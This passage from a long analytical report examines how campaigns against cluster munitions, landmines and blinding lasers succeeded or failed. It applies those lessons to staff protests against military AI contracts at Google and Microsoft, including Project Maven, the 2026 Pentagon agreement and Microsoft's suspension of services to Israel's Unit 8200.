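A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small bombs, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many of them fail to explode and then act like landmines. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans all cluster munitions. It has 112 member states, and there is no confirmed case of a member using, producing or transferring the weapons since joining, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). Forty-two members have destroyed their declared stockpiles, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions. This is outcome 5, and for those countries outcome 4 as well.

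The United States, Russia and China did not join the convention, so it could not directly stop an American manufacturer. It could still put pressure on one through investors, because banks and funds in member countries didn't want to finance a weapon their governments had outlawed. The Dutch peace organisation PAX published lists of who financed the makers. Its 2016 update found 49 financial institutions with about $12.4 billion invested in Textron, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions*. Textron, an American conglomerate, made the CBU-105, a cluster bomb that the Saudi-led coalition had used in Yemen.

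In June 2016 the US House of Representatives came within 12 votes of suspending transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia. On 30 August Textron announced that it would stop making the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Statement During Open Society Foundations Event End US Cluster Bombs* (2016) credits the treaty and years of activism, "even if Textron will never admit it". Textron itself cited reduced orders and politics. Its sales needed approval from the administration and Congress, and it said in a regulatory filing, quoted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Last US Cluster Bomb Maker Ending Production*, that "the current political environment has made it difficult to obtain these approvals".

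These explanations are compatible. Shame had made the bomb hard for politicians to approve, and without approvals Textron had few customers. It is less clear that the investors had much direct influence. Leaving the business was expensive, which the landmine pledges had not been. Textron expected restructuring charges of $110 million to $140 million, largely because of the decision, according to Defense Daily's *Textron To Take Restructuring Charge, Stop Production Of Sensor Fuzed Weapon*. Orbital ATK, which made a key component, also stopped, and campaigners knew of no remaining American producer.

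The investors' influence and its limit are both easier to see in Israel. The state-owned company IMI Systems had developed a new cluster shell, the M999, which the US military began testing in 2017. The private company Elbit Systems bought IMI in 2018. After a backlash from investors in countries that had signed the convention, Elbit cancelled the shell and pledged not to make cluster weapons. The Israeli government had meanwhile set up another state-owned company, Tomer, which had no such restriction. The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) revealed that the Pentagon signed a $210 million contract with Tomer in September 2025 for the same shell, renamed the XM1208.

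Shareholders could make a private company withdraw, but a government then supplied the weapon through a replacement company that had no private shareholders to offend. A US Army publication from 2024 even lists Elbit as a production partner. The Army also wants to move production to the United States. Truthout's *Human Rights Groups Call on Congress to Stop Purchase* reports that it has asked for bids from contractors able to make at least 30,000 XM1208 rounds a year.

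The new shell shows some influence from the campaign, because the Army designed it to leave less than 1% of its bomblets unexploded. If it performs as promised, that is outcome 2. Campaigners have reason to doubt that it will. The manufacturer of an earlier Israeli model advertised a dangerous dud rate below 0.1%, but researchers who examined the 2006 strikes in Lebanon found that about 10% of the bomblets had failed to explode.

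The stigma may also have affected American conduct in war. The United States has not used cluster munitions in its own operations since 2009, according to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026). But it kept its old stocks, and in 2017 it dropped a plan to stop using the least reliable weapons by 2019.

### Blinding lasers, banned before armies used them

Campaigners against autonomous weapons want to ban them before they are common, and the best precedent is the ban on blinding lasers. By the early 1990s, lasers that could permanently blind soldiers were practical. A Chinese state company was advertising one, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that was meant to find and disrupt enemy optics but could also blind anyone looking through them. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had been pressing for a ban for years. In October 1995, states adopted a protocol to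 the CCW that prohibits using or transferring laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser the same month.

The case of blinding lasers comes unusually close to proving outcome 4. The weapon was feasible, an army was paying for it, and its cancellation coincided with the ban. Governments were the main target of the pressure, and shaming manufacturers played little part. No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since.

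However, armies gave up very little under the ban. They kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, and the protocol does not cover blindness that results incidentally from such legitimate uses. They could also still shoot enemy soldiers. This helps explain why the United States, Russia and China all accepted the protocol, which required consensus. States that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions had to negotiate outside the CCW, without the largest military powers. States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise have to choose between a limited ban that those powers accept and a stronger one without them.

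### Governments that changed their minds

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made some governments want the condemned weapons again. Russia used cluster munitions extensively from the start, and Ukraine used them too. In July 2023 the Biden administration decided to send Ukraine some of its old cluster munitions, saying that Ukraine was running out of ordinary ammunition. It had announced at least seven transfers by October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions States Should Uphold Ban Treaty* (2025). In November and December 2024 it also promised Ukraine antipersonnel mines, ending the 32-year US moratorium on exporting them.

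Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025. Its government argued that the country needed an effective weapon that Russia was free to use. No state had left the convention before, and at least 47 countries condemned the decision.

Five countries then left the Mine Ban Treaty: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five are on or near Russia's border, and they cited the "security situation in our region", ABC News reported. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines, according to Abramson. Ukraine could not legally leave, because the treaty does not allow withdrawal during an armed conflict. It declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, but the other members said this was impossible.

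American restraint weakened at about the same time. On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that lets US forces use landmines anywhere in the world, replacing the Biden administration's tighter limits. The United States and Türkiye disclosed plans in 2026 to send more cluster munitions to Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026). The coalition that monitors cluster munitions counted at least 1,063 casualties from them in 2025, one of its highest yearly totals, including at least 927 in Ukraine.

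The treaties have survived these reversals. The Mine Ban Treaty still binds 162 countries, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined it recently. Although the stigma was weakest where governments felt most threatened, the five states that left evidently still took the treaty seriously as law, because they gave formal notice and waited six months instead of quietly breaking the rules.

### How AI compares

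The campaigns that worked had some advantages, and military AI has only a few of them.

Shaming was easier because the weapons were recognisable objects with one purpose that anyone could understand. Even so, the definition of a landmine shifted once a ban seemed likely. In the 1990s the Pentagon began to call its Claymore mines "command-detonated munitions", which left nearly a million of them out of its official count of landmines. Governments have much more room to redefine autonomous weapons. A drone that picks its own targets might still attract its own stigma, as blinding lasers did. But people can condemn only some uses of a general-purpose language model, not the model itself, as with the Motorola chip or the plastic powder that General Electric sold to an Italian mine factory.

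Motorola responded by promising not to *knowingly* sell its products for one particular use. An AI company can make the same promise, and it may be able to see more of how customers use its product than a chip maker could, because their requests often go through servers run by the company or its partners. It will see much less if the model runs on a classified military network.

The victims of these weapons were also visible, and their injuries pointed to the cause. Napalm leaves distinctive burns, and deminers can identify a bomblet in a field. When software proposes a target and a missile hits it, the wounds look like those from any other missile strike. Investigators would need the military's records to show that software was involved, so campaigners against military AI may struggle to find an equivalent of the *Ramparts* photographs.

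Shaming was easier when a weapon had few makers. One plant made nearly all the napalm, and Textron was the last American company making cluster bombs. Only a few companies make the most capable AI models, and most of them sell mainly to civilians, so they have more in common with Motorola than with Alliant. That makes them good targets for a campaign. But suppliers can be replaced, as Elbit's withdrawal showed, and armed forces can also turn to open-weight models.

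Other countries could check whether a government was keeping its promises on mines and cluster munitions, because the government could count its stockpile and destroy it in front of witnesses. Software can't be counted this way, and an update could let a drone that now needs an operator's approval attack without it. The ban on blinding lasers is also hard to verify, since it depends on what a laser's designers intended, but it has largely held, probably because armies had little reason to cheat.

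This suggests that military value matters more than the other conditions. In 1996 fifteen retired American officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, the US commander in the 1991 Gulf War, publicly wrote that antipersonnel mines were "not essential". A similar group would be hard to find for AI after its part in the 2026 air campaign against Iran. A government can also change its view of a weapon after joining a treaty. Finland joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines, but now plans to manufacture them again. If a ban on autonomous weapons had been in force when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russia's neighbours would have had the same reason to leave it.

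## Staff protest at Google, 2018 to 2026

The students who protested against Dow tried to discourage graduates from working there, but recruitment held steady. Google's protesters already worked for the company they wanted to change. Their protest against Project Maven succeeded in 2018, but much the same methods failed against the classified agreement of 2026.

### How dissent acts on a company

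Employees who are hard to replace can make a contract expensive for their employer by leaving, and can also discourage others from joining. One employee who resigned over Project Maven, quoted in Wccftech's *Google Goes Through First Known Mass Resignations as Employees Quit*, said, "I could not in good faith recommend anyone join Google".

Leaks make internal disputes public. When Google's head of cloud computing told staff in June 2018 that the company would leave Maven, three people passed her remarks to the technology site Gizmodo, which published the news the same day. Managers may also share their staff's unease. About 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents openly signed a protest letter in April 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. Executives can't easily dismiss them as junior staff who don't understand the business.

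In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Gemini, said that staff leverage had never been very direct and came from "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough" that the company gave them up. On this view, executives compare the trouble their staff can cause with what they would lose by refusing the customer. A protest as strong as an earlier successful one can therefore fail if executives now have more to lose by refusing.

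### Project Maven and the principles of 2018

Google signed its 18-month contract to analyse drone footage for Maven in September 2017, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud division, was trying to break into a government market that Amazon and Microsoft dominated.

Most people learned of the work in March 2018, when Gizmodo revealed it (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). Google called its part "non-offensive". A spokesman said that most of the people who signed the protest letter had done so before the company could explain the situation, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The business of war*. According to the same article, the software could help the military aim drone strikes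 better. Both sides had a point, because Google was not building a weapon but was helping to find things that a weapon might hit.

The roughly 4,000 signatories wanted Google to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They warned that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*). To the objection that other companies would do the work, they replied that the participation of Microsoft and Amazon "doesn't make this any less risky for Google" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018). This reply concerned Google's reputation and conscience and did not dispute that the Pentagon could get the software elsewhere.

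At least a dozen employees resigned, out of a workforce in the tens of thousands. On 1 June Greene told her staff that Google would let the contract run out in March 2019 and would not sign another. According to Gizmodo's report, quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), she said that the backlash had been terrible for the company and that Google had taken on Maven when it was pursuing military work more aggressively.

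Evidence of motive like this is rare so soon after a decision. It is second-hand, but it came from several people who were present and is consistent with the timing. Staff pressure clearly produced outcome 1, Google's withdrawal, though the company finished the work it had already agreed to do.

A set of AI Principles followed that month. Google listed four kinds of application for which it would not design or deploy AI:

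- technologies likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk, Google would go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweighed it);
- weapons, and any other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury";
- surveillance tools that breach "internationally accepted norms";
- anything whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of human rights and international law.

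The employees had asked for much more. Google said in the same document that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The weapons exclusion depended on a technology's principal purpose or implementation. That test is workable for a guidance system but much harder to apply to a model like Gemini, which has no principal purpose and whose maker may never learn how a military customer has implemented it. The principles also gave no one outside the company a role in enforcing them.

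They did have some early effect. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract that could last up to ten years and be worth up to $10 billion. Its spokesman said the company "couldn't be assured that [the contract] would align with our AI Principles" and that parts of the work went beyond its government certifications (Fox Business, *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*).

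The second reason was serious because Google had provisional approval to handle government data at a "moderate" level of security, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearance, according to Firstpost's *Google to no longer bid for $10 billion cloud computing Pentagon data*. Google also said it would have bid for portions of JEDI if the Pentagon had been willing to split the contract, according to Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*. If Google expected to lose, it gave up little by citing its principles. The protest probably contributed to the withdrawal, but JEDI is much weaker evidence of staff power than Maven.

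### The way back to military work

The Pentagon later cancelled JEDI, and in December 2022 it divided a successor contract worth up to $9 billion among Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Google had said it wanted this kind of shared contract. Cloud computing for the military did not obviously breach the AI Principles, so the company could work for the Pentagon again without changing them.

The next organised objection came from DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014 under an agreement that, according to DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, kept the laboratory's technology out of military and intelligence work. In a letter dated 16 May 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees urged Google to drop its military contracts. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reported that they made up about 5% of the laboratory's staff. Their complaints included Google's cloud contract with Israel,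 and they argued that such work violated the company's own principles, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*.

On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new AI principles for Google, without the earlier exclusions on weapons and surveillance. Staff could no longer object to a weapons contract by pointing to a public rule against it. Hassabis has justified the change by saying that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail, and he said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". He may have meant that the company still weighs benefits against harms, which was also the first test in the 2018 list. But the 2018 principles also ruled out weapons whatever the supposed benefits, and the new ones did not.

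### The agreement of April 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept the "any lawful use" clause. Google's position was unsettled at first, and its withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest in February suggests it was still willing to turn down some work that was plainly about weapons.

Employees learned from press reports that a classified agreement was close. Nearly 600 of them signed an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and by early May the total had reached about 1,000, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan. The signatories asked Google to refuse all classified work, arguing that nothing less could guarantee that the company's AI would not contribute to serious harm. This would have ruled out harmless uses too, but neither the signatories nor Google could expect to see what the military did with a model on a secret network.

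Google signed the agreement anyway, and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. In a statement to The New York Times, reproduced by traeai, spokeswoman Jenn Crider said Google remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI "for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". The agreement contains similar language but places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon.

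Google had not announced the negotiations or the signing internally, according to the DeepMind researcher, and its memo on military partnerships did not mention the agreement. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, told Bloomberg that the company had answered staff concerns by encouraging people to trust its leaders.

### One attempt to move the people at the top

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. He thought mass protest would fail. Google had already ignored a large petition about its work for immigration enforcement, and he guessed that it wouldn't care if a hundred ordinary research engineers resigned. He reasoned that AI teams depend on a few stars, so a threat to leave from ten of them, or perhaps only one, might be enough. A small group also seemed harder to break up. If several executives threatened to leave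 together, Google could offer some of them large bonuses to stay, and the rest might back down.

In late February, Turner wrote a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project, to take up the employees' cause. Dean had joined as roughly the thirtieth employee and was revered inside the company. He had also signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 people at DeepMind and Google Research signed the petition within a day or two.

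Dean did take a public risk in March, when he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon while Google officially stayed silent. A week later he had lunch with Turner, who proposed that Dean lead a new body to review military contracts. Turner had written 25 pages of contract terms and rules for the body. For example, if Google's leaders overruled it, they would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all AI staff. Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has not described the rest of the conversation.

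Turner then sent the proposal straight to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. More junior colleagues looked at it and seemed keen, but the senior staff never gave him an answer. Other senior managers had assured him for weeks that Google would not sign such a deal. He also sought help outside the company. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed at a conference to push for a statement from the association he led and promised a poll of its members, but neither appeared.

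This account comes from one disappointed participant, Turner. Some of it rests on public acts, such as Dean's signature on the brief, but the rest depends on Turner's memory and what he could see from his position. He believes that Dean could have stopped the agreement but didn't even threaten to leave, reasoning that a threat would have won at least some binding terms. That conclusion doesn't follow, because Dean may have made a threat in private and Pichai may have preferred losing him to fighting the government.

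Turner's campaign was not a fair test of the idea that a few irreplaceable people hold the leverage, because no such person is known to have threatened to resign before the signing. The campaign did expose a practical weakness in the idea, since the people with the most leverage often have good reasons not to use it. Hassabis has said that he wants a seat at the table so that he can help decide safety questions when they arise, and he would lose that seat if he resigned. Turner replies that the seat produced no binding concession on this contract, though he accepts that it may have averted something worse.

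Dean left Google that summer, about three months after the agreement. Turner praised him for keeping his pledge, but noted that no public information links his departure to the Pentagon.

The campaign may have had a small effect on the Pentagon. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. They worried that it might back out again, because it had dropped Maven in 2018 and several of its researchers had signed the brief for Anthropic. Turner, who had recruited Dean and nearly half of the other DeepMind signatories, thinks he added to this hesitation. If so, staff dissent may have delayed the agreement a little, which would be outcome 3. Any delay did the military little harm, since OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to similar terms.

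### Resignations and the union

Turner left on 9 June 2026 without another job. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security, resigned at about the same time. He said that management had lost its moral compass and that his decision had become "unavoidable" (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Mayrhofer was the only other person Turner knew of who had left over the agreement by then.

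Liguori resigned in October. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently through power grids, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Google's contract with Israel first made her question her job. She stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon agreement, taking sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter, she urged her colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer expected the technology to have a net positive effect on society.

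Her departure seems to have had some effect on DeepMind's employment terms, though not on its military work. She published the company's employment agreement for researchers, which barred them for life from disparaging the company. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in November that other London employees were growing frustrated with these restrictions. DeepMind is now looking to amend the clauses retroactively, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). Steinhorn's newsletter belongs to a labour public-relations firm and relies heavily on union supporters, so its claims about the mood inside the company need some caution.

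Each of these resignations reached outcome 1 for the person who left. None is known to have changed the agreement.

Other DeepMind employees in Britain have turned to unions to apply more lasting pressure than a petition would. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98% of its members at DeepMind who voted had backed a bid for recognition, jointly with another union, Unite. The employees want Google to end the use of its AI by the Pentagon and the Israeli military, restore the 2018 exclusions, create an independent ethics body and give individuals the right to refuse work on moral grounds. The CWU said the campaign would include "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

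The 98% figure is weak evidence of opinion across DeepMind, because only CWU members voted. Google made the same point when it said there had been "no vote to unionize", and added that it valued constructive dialogue with employees. On 20 May it rejected voluntary recognition but agreed to negotiate through a state-backed conciliation service, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

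The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot if it finds that they have enough support (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026, citing WIRED). John Chadfield of the CWU said that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A DeepMind spokesman, Tom Hewett, said that the company had listened to employees on both sides and had "acted in good faith from the outset". Google is, however, letting another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices under a new law (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026).

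At the start of December the organisers expected a ballot soon. Steinhorn says the unions would represent 1,200 employees, somewhat more than the 1,000 in earlier reports. If the unions win, Google will have to recognise them, but it may not have to bargain over military contracts. Steinhorn says Google's legal position is that staff can negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay but not over which projects they work on.

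Google may be right about what the law can compel. The unions themselves asked for bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays" in Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched*, an appeal to Google's British staff that followed the 2023 layoffs. Even so, a recognised union would give objectors an organisation that management could not shut down the way it can a mailing list.

### Why the same method failed in 2026

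The 2026 protest drew about a quarter as many signatures as the 2018 one, but the more important change was probably that Google had more to lose by refusing military work. In 2018 staff persuaded the company not to renew one 18-month contract. In 2026 they asked it to stay out of classified work altogether, at a time when the government was punishing a competitor for holding out.

Closed internal forums explain part of the fall in numbers. Nolan interviewed a former employee with the same surname, Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven. She said Google had learned from the episode and then shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Some employees in 2026 did not know the open letter existed. Employees could still organise, however. Turner posted his objections in a DeepMind discussion channel, received more than 125 hearts, and privately asked those who had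 reacted to sign his petition. Secrecy may have mattered more than the closed forums. When news of Maven broke, staff still had almost a year of the contract to fight over, but the 2026 letter became public only hours before reports that Google had signed.

Laura Nolan also blamed layoffs, which make people more afraid to lose their jobs, and the hope among technology companies that AI will replace some engineers. Google's workers are worried about layoffs, and in July 2026 union leaders delivered a petition for protections with 4,500 signatures, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). But that petition had more signatures than the Maven letter, so fear had not stopped thousands of people from signing, though it may have made them less willing to resign. The explanation fits DeepMind least well, since researchers with the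 skills it needs are scarce and, by Steinhorn's account, it has had no layoffs in years.

Google could also argue in 2026 that its rivals had already signed, but this can't fully explain the different outcome, because the Maven signatories faced the same argument about Microsoft and Amazon and still won. The difference in 2026 was that unhappy researchers had fewer places to go. By May, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms, and Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that had refused. A threat to leave for a competitor on moral grounds is less convincing when most competitors have similar contracts, and Google has less reason to fear that its contract will put off recruits.

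Google had been moving towards work with the Pentagon for years, for political and commercial reasons. Greene was pursuing military business before Maven became public, the company joined the shared cloud contract in 2022, and it dropped the weapons exclusion in 2025. All of this happened before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so fear of similar treatment can't explain Google's change of direction. By 2026 the executives were defending a policy they had chosen rather than an embarrassing experiment like Maven in 2018.

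Fear of retaliation best explains why Google accepted such weak terms. When it left Maven and JEDI, it lost some business but suffered no known punishment. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing the "any lawful use" clause, and Google could argue that refusing it too would bring serious legal and business risks. Turner had warned colleagues of this pressure in a memo, citing Google's many government contracts and its exposure to antitrust cases. No document from Google's leadership has confirmed that fear decided the matter, and a company that "proudly" works with the military might have signed without any threat.

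To outweigh a risk of that size, staff would need to threaten something much more damaging to Google than a petition, such as stopping work on Gemini. Liguori thinks AI companies could not withstand such a strike, because their models need constant maintenance. She also said DeepMind's staff were not close to striking.

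## Cutting off one military customer: Microsoft, Amazon and Google in Israel

Google's staff asked the company in 2026 to stay out of all classified work. A group of Microsoft employees had already made a narrower demand, that the company stop serving Israel's military because of its conduct. They partly succeeded in September 2025, when Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit. No American technology company was previously known to have withdrawn services from the Israeli military since the Gaza war began, according to Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud* (2025). Campaigners at Google and Amazon, which share a cloud contract with the Israeli government, have won nothing comparable.

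### A year of protest

The employees' group called itself No Azure for Apartheid, after Microsoft's cloud service. Hossam Nasr, an Azure engineer, helped start it after learning that the Israeli military was using the service in its Gaza campaign. In October 2024 he organised a vigil on the company's campus. By his account in an In These Times article, *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, Microsoft dismissed him by telephone the next day. In spring 2025 the company fired two software engineers who had disrupted its fiftieth-anniversary event. Protesters then interrupted most of the main speeches on the first morning of its developer conference in May, including chief executive Satya Nadella's.

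The Associated Press had meanwhile investigated the military's use of Microsoft's products. Microsoft responded on 15 May, and Fortune described the response as apparently the company's first public acknowledgement of its deep involvement in the war. Microsoft (2025) confirmed that it sold the Israeli defence ministry cloud and AI services, including translation. It said that an internal review and a review by an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms of service.

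Microsoft also conceded that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds, so its review could not rule out much.

### The phone calls in the Netherlands

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published an investigation into Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli military and resembles the US National Security Agency. The unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' mobile phone calls, millions a day, on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform so that its officers could replay and analyse them. Its staff had a slogan for the project, "A million calls an hour", according to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a later Guardian report carried by the Irish Examiner.

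Sources said the archive held up to 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026), leaked Microsoft documents showed 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, but it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources said officers had used the archived calls to prepare airstrikes in Gaza. The project began after Nadella met the unit's commander in 2021. Microsoft says Nadella did not know what kind of data the unit planned to store.

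Nine days after the investigation appeared, Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. Protests escalated during the review. Police arrested 25 people in eight days, and seven demonstrators barricaded themselves in the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Microsoft fires 2 employees arrested during pro-Palestine protest*. Microsoft fired four employees, including two who had joined the sit-in, over protests on its premises, according to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company’s ties to Israel*.

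A month later, on 25 September, Smith told staff that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit within the Israeli defence ministry.

### Terms of service as a lever

Microsoft's standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, and the lawyers had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including records of the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft could therefore present the withdrawal as enforcement of a rule that applied to every customer, and Smith announced no policy on the war. Relying on an existing rule also allowed managers to act without agreeing with the protesters they had just fired.

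But someone has to prove the breach, and a cloud company is badly placed to do so. Microsoft would not open the ministry's files because it promises its customers privacy, so the lawyers worked from the company's financial records, documents and messages. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting, which drew partly on outside sources who had information that Microsoft "could not access". Some of the evidence came from leaked company documents. Nobody has said publicly who leaked them, but if employees did, they may have achieved more by leaking than by demonstrating.

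The Guardian credited its own investigation with the decision, while Nasr pointed out to The Verge that the decision came less than a month after the sit-in. The timing supports the Guardian's account. Months of protest and an earlier press investigation had produced only the May review, which cleared the company. The difference in August was new evidence. The protests probably made it harder for Microsoft to let the second review drag on.

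The rule that Microsoft enforced, against mass surveillance, was also much narrower than the one it had described in May, when it said its terms barred any use of its cloud and AI services "that inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". Read literally, that would stop an army from using Azure for almost anything close to the fighting. Microsoft has not publicly applied this broader rule to the airstrikes that the calls reportedly helped to prepare, so campaigners got further with the specific rule about surveillance. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* described the same terms as prohibiting "certain uses", with mass surveillance as the example.

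Where a breach can be shown, a cloud company can switch off a service it has already sold, which Motorola could not do with the chips that turned up in landmines. An analysis in Lawfare called this ability a "kill switch" that private companies can now use to limit surveillance by states.

### What the unit lost

Unit 8200 probably kept the recordings. It appears to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's August report, more than six weeks before Microsoft announced that it had disabled any services. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services. Amazon did not comment.

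Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* predicted that changing suppliers could take months, because the military would have to move data, adapt to a new platform and retrain people. So the unit may have spent some time without the tools it had used to search the calls. The campaign achieved outcome 1 for some services to one unit, and perhaps a little of outcome 3, but there is no evidence that the surveillance stopped.

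According to its June 2026 summary, Microsoft still provides the ministry with software, professional services, cloud storage and AI, and helps to defend Israel's networks. Shehadi (2026), in *Revealed*, reported that Microsoft had signed a $125 million contract with Israel in 2024, during the first year of the war, though the company did not confirm what the contract covered.

The company's Israeli branch suffered more. Headquarters sent a team to find out whether local managers had been open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The head of the branch, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026 along with several other managers. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that the inquiry examined whether some employees in Tel Aviv had felt conflicting loyalties to the company and the military. Several employees who managed projects for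 Unit 8200 had served in it or were reservists.

Microsoft left these departures out of its summary. It promised closer review of national-security contracts before signing them, a fresh look at employees' foreign security clearances, periodic checks on how its policies apply as circumstances change, clearer guidance for staff, and an anonymous channel for concerns. These measures could change the terms of later sales (outcome 2), but outsiders will struggle to tell whether they do. The digital-rights group EFF praised Microsoft for acting but complained that it had never explained exactly which services it suspended. In December 2025, shareholders voted down a proposal to assess the company's human-rights checks, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026).

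The Israeli military has also been reducing its dependence on Microsoft. By May 2026 its computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, according to estimates in Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. The ministry's contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted a smaller one, mainly for simple products such as desktop software. The dispute can't explain the whole shift, because Israel had chosen Amazon and Google as its main cloud suppliers in 2021 and civilian ministries were moving to them as well.

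### Project Nimbus, a contract written with protest in mind

That 2021 contract, Project Nimbus, is worth $1.2 billion over an initial seven years and covers the military as well as the ministries. Israeli officials drafting it worried that employees, shareholders or foreign courts might push a supplier to cut Israel off. One document described the danger that a company would decide "a certain customer is causing them damage" and stop selling to it.

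According to leaked finance ministry documents described in *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a +972 Magazine report republished by The Wire, the contract forbids Google and Amazon to suspend or restrict Israel's use of their services, even if Israel breaches their terms of service or the companies change their policies. A company that did so would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israel may use any service it likes as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. The Pentagon later demanded a similar "any lawful use" clause, which also replaces the supplier's rules with the customer's own law.

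The officials also planned for a foreign court ordering one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and keep the handover secret. The company was to alert Israel by sending it a payment based on the dialling code of the court's country, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). Amazon said it had no processes for getting round its confidentiality obligations, and Google said any suggestion of illegality was false.

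Google also says that its ordinary terms of service and acceptable-use policy govern Nimbus. But The Intercept had earlier reported an email in which a Google lawyer warned that winning would mean accepting a "non negotiable contract" on terms that favoured the government. Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept these conditions. If so, Israel picked the suppliers that had agreed in advance not to cut off a customer in the way Microsoft did four years later.

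Google employees protested anyway, staging sit-ins on 16 April 2024 at offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and, by the organisers' count, about 50 within a week. It said they had disrupted the workplace.

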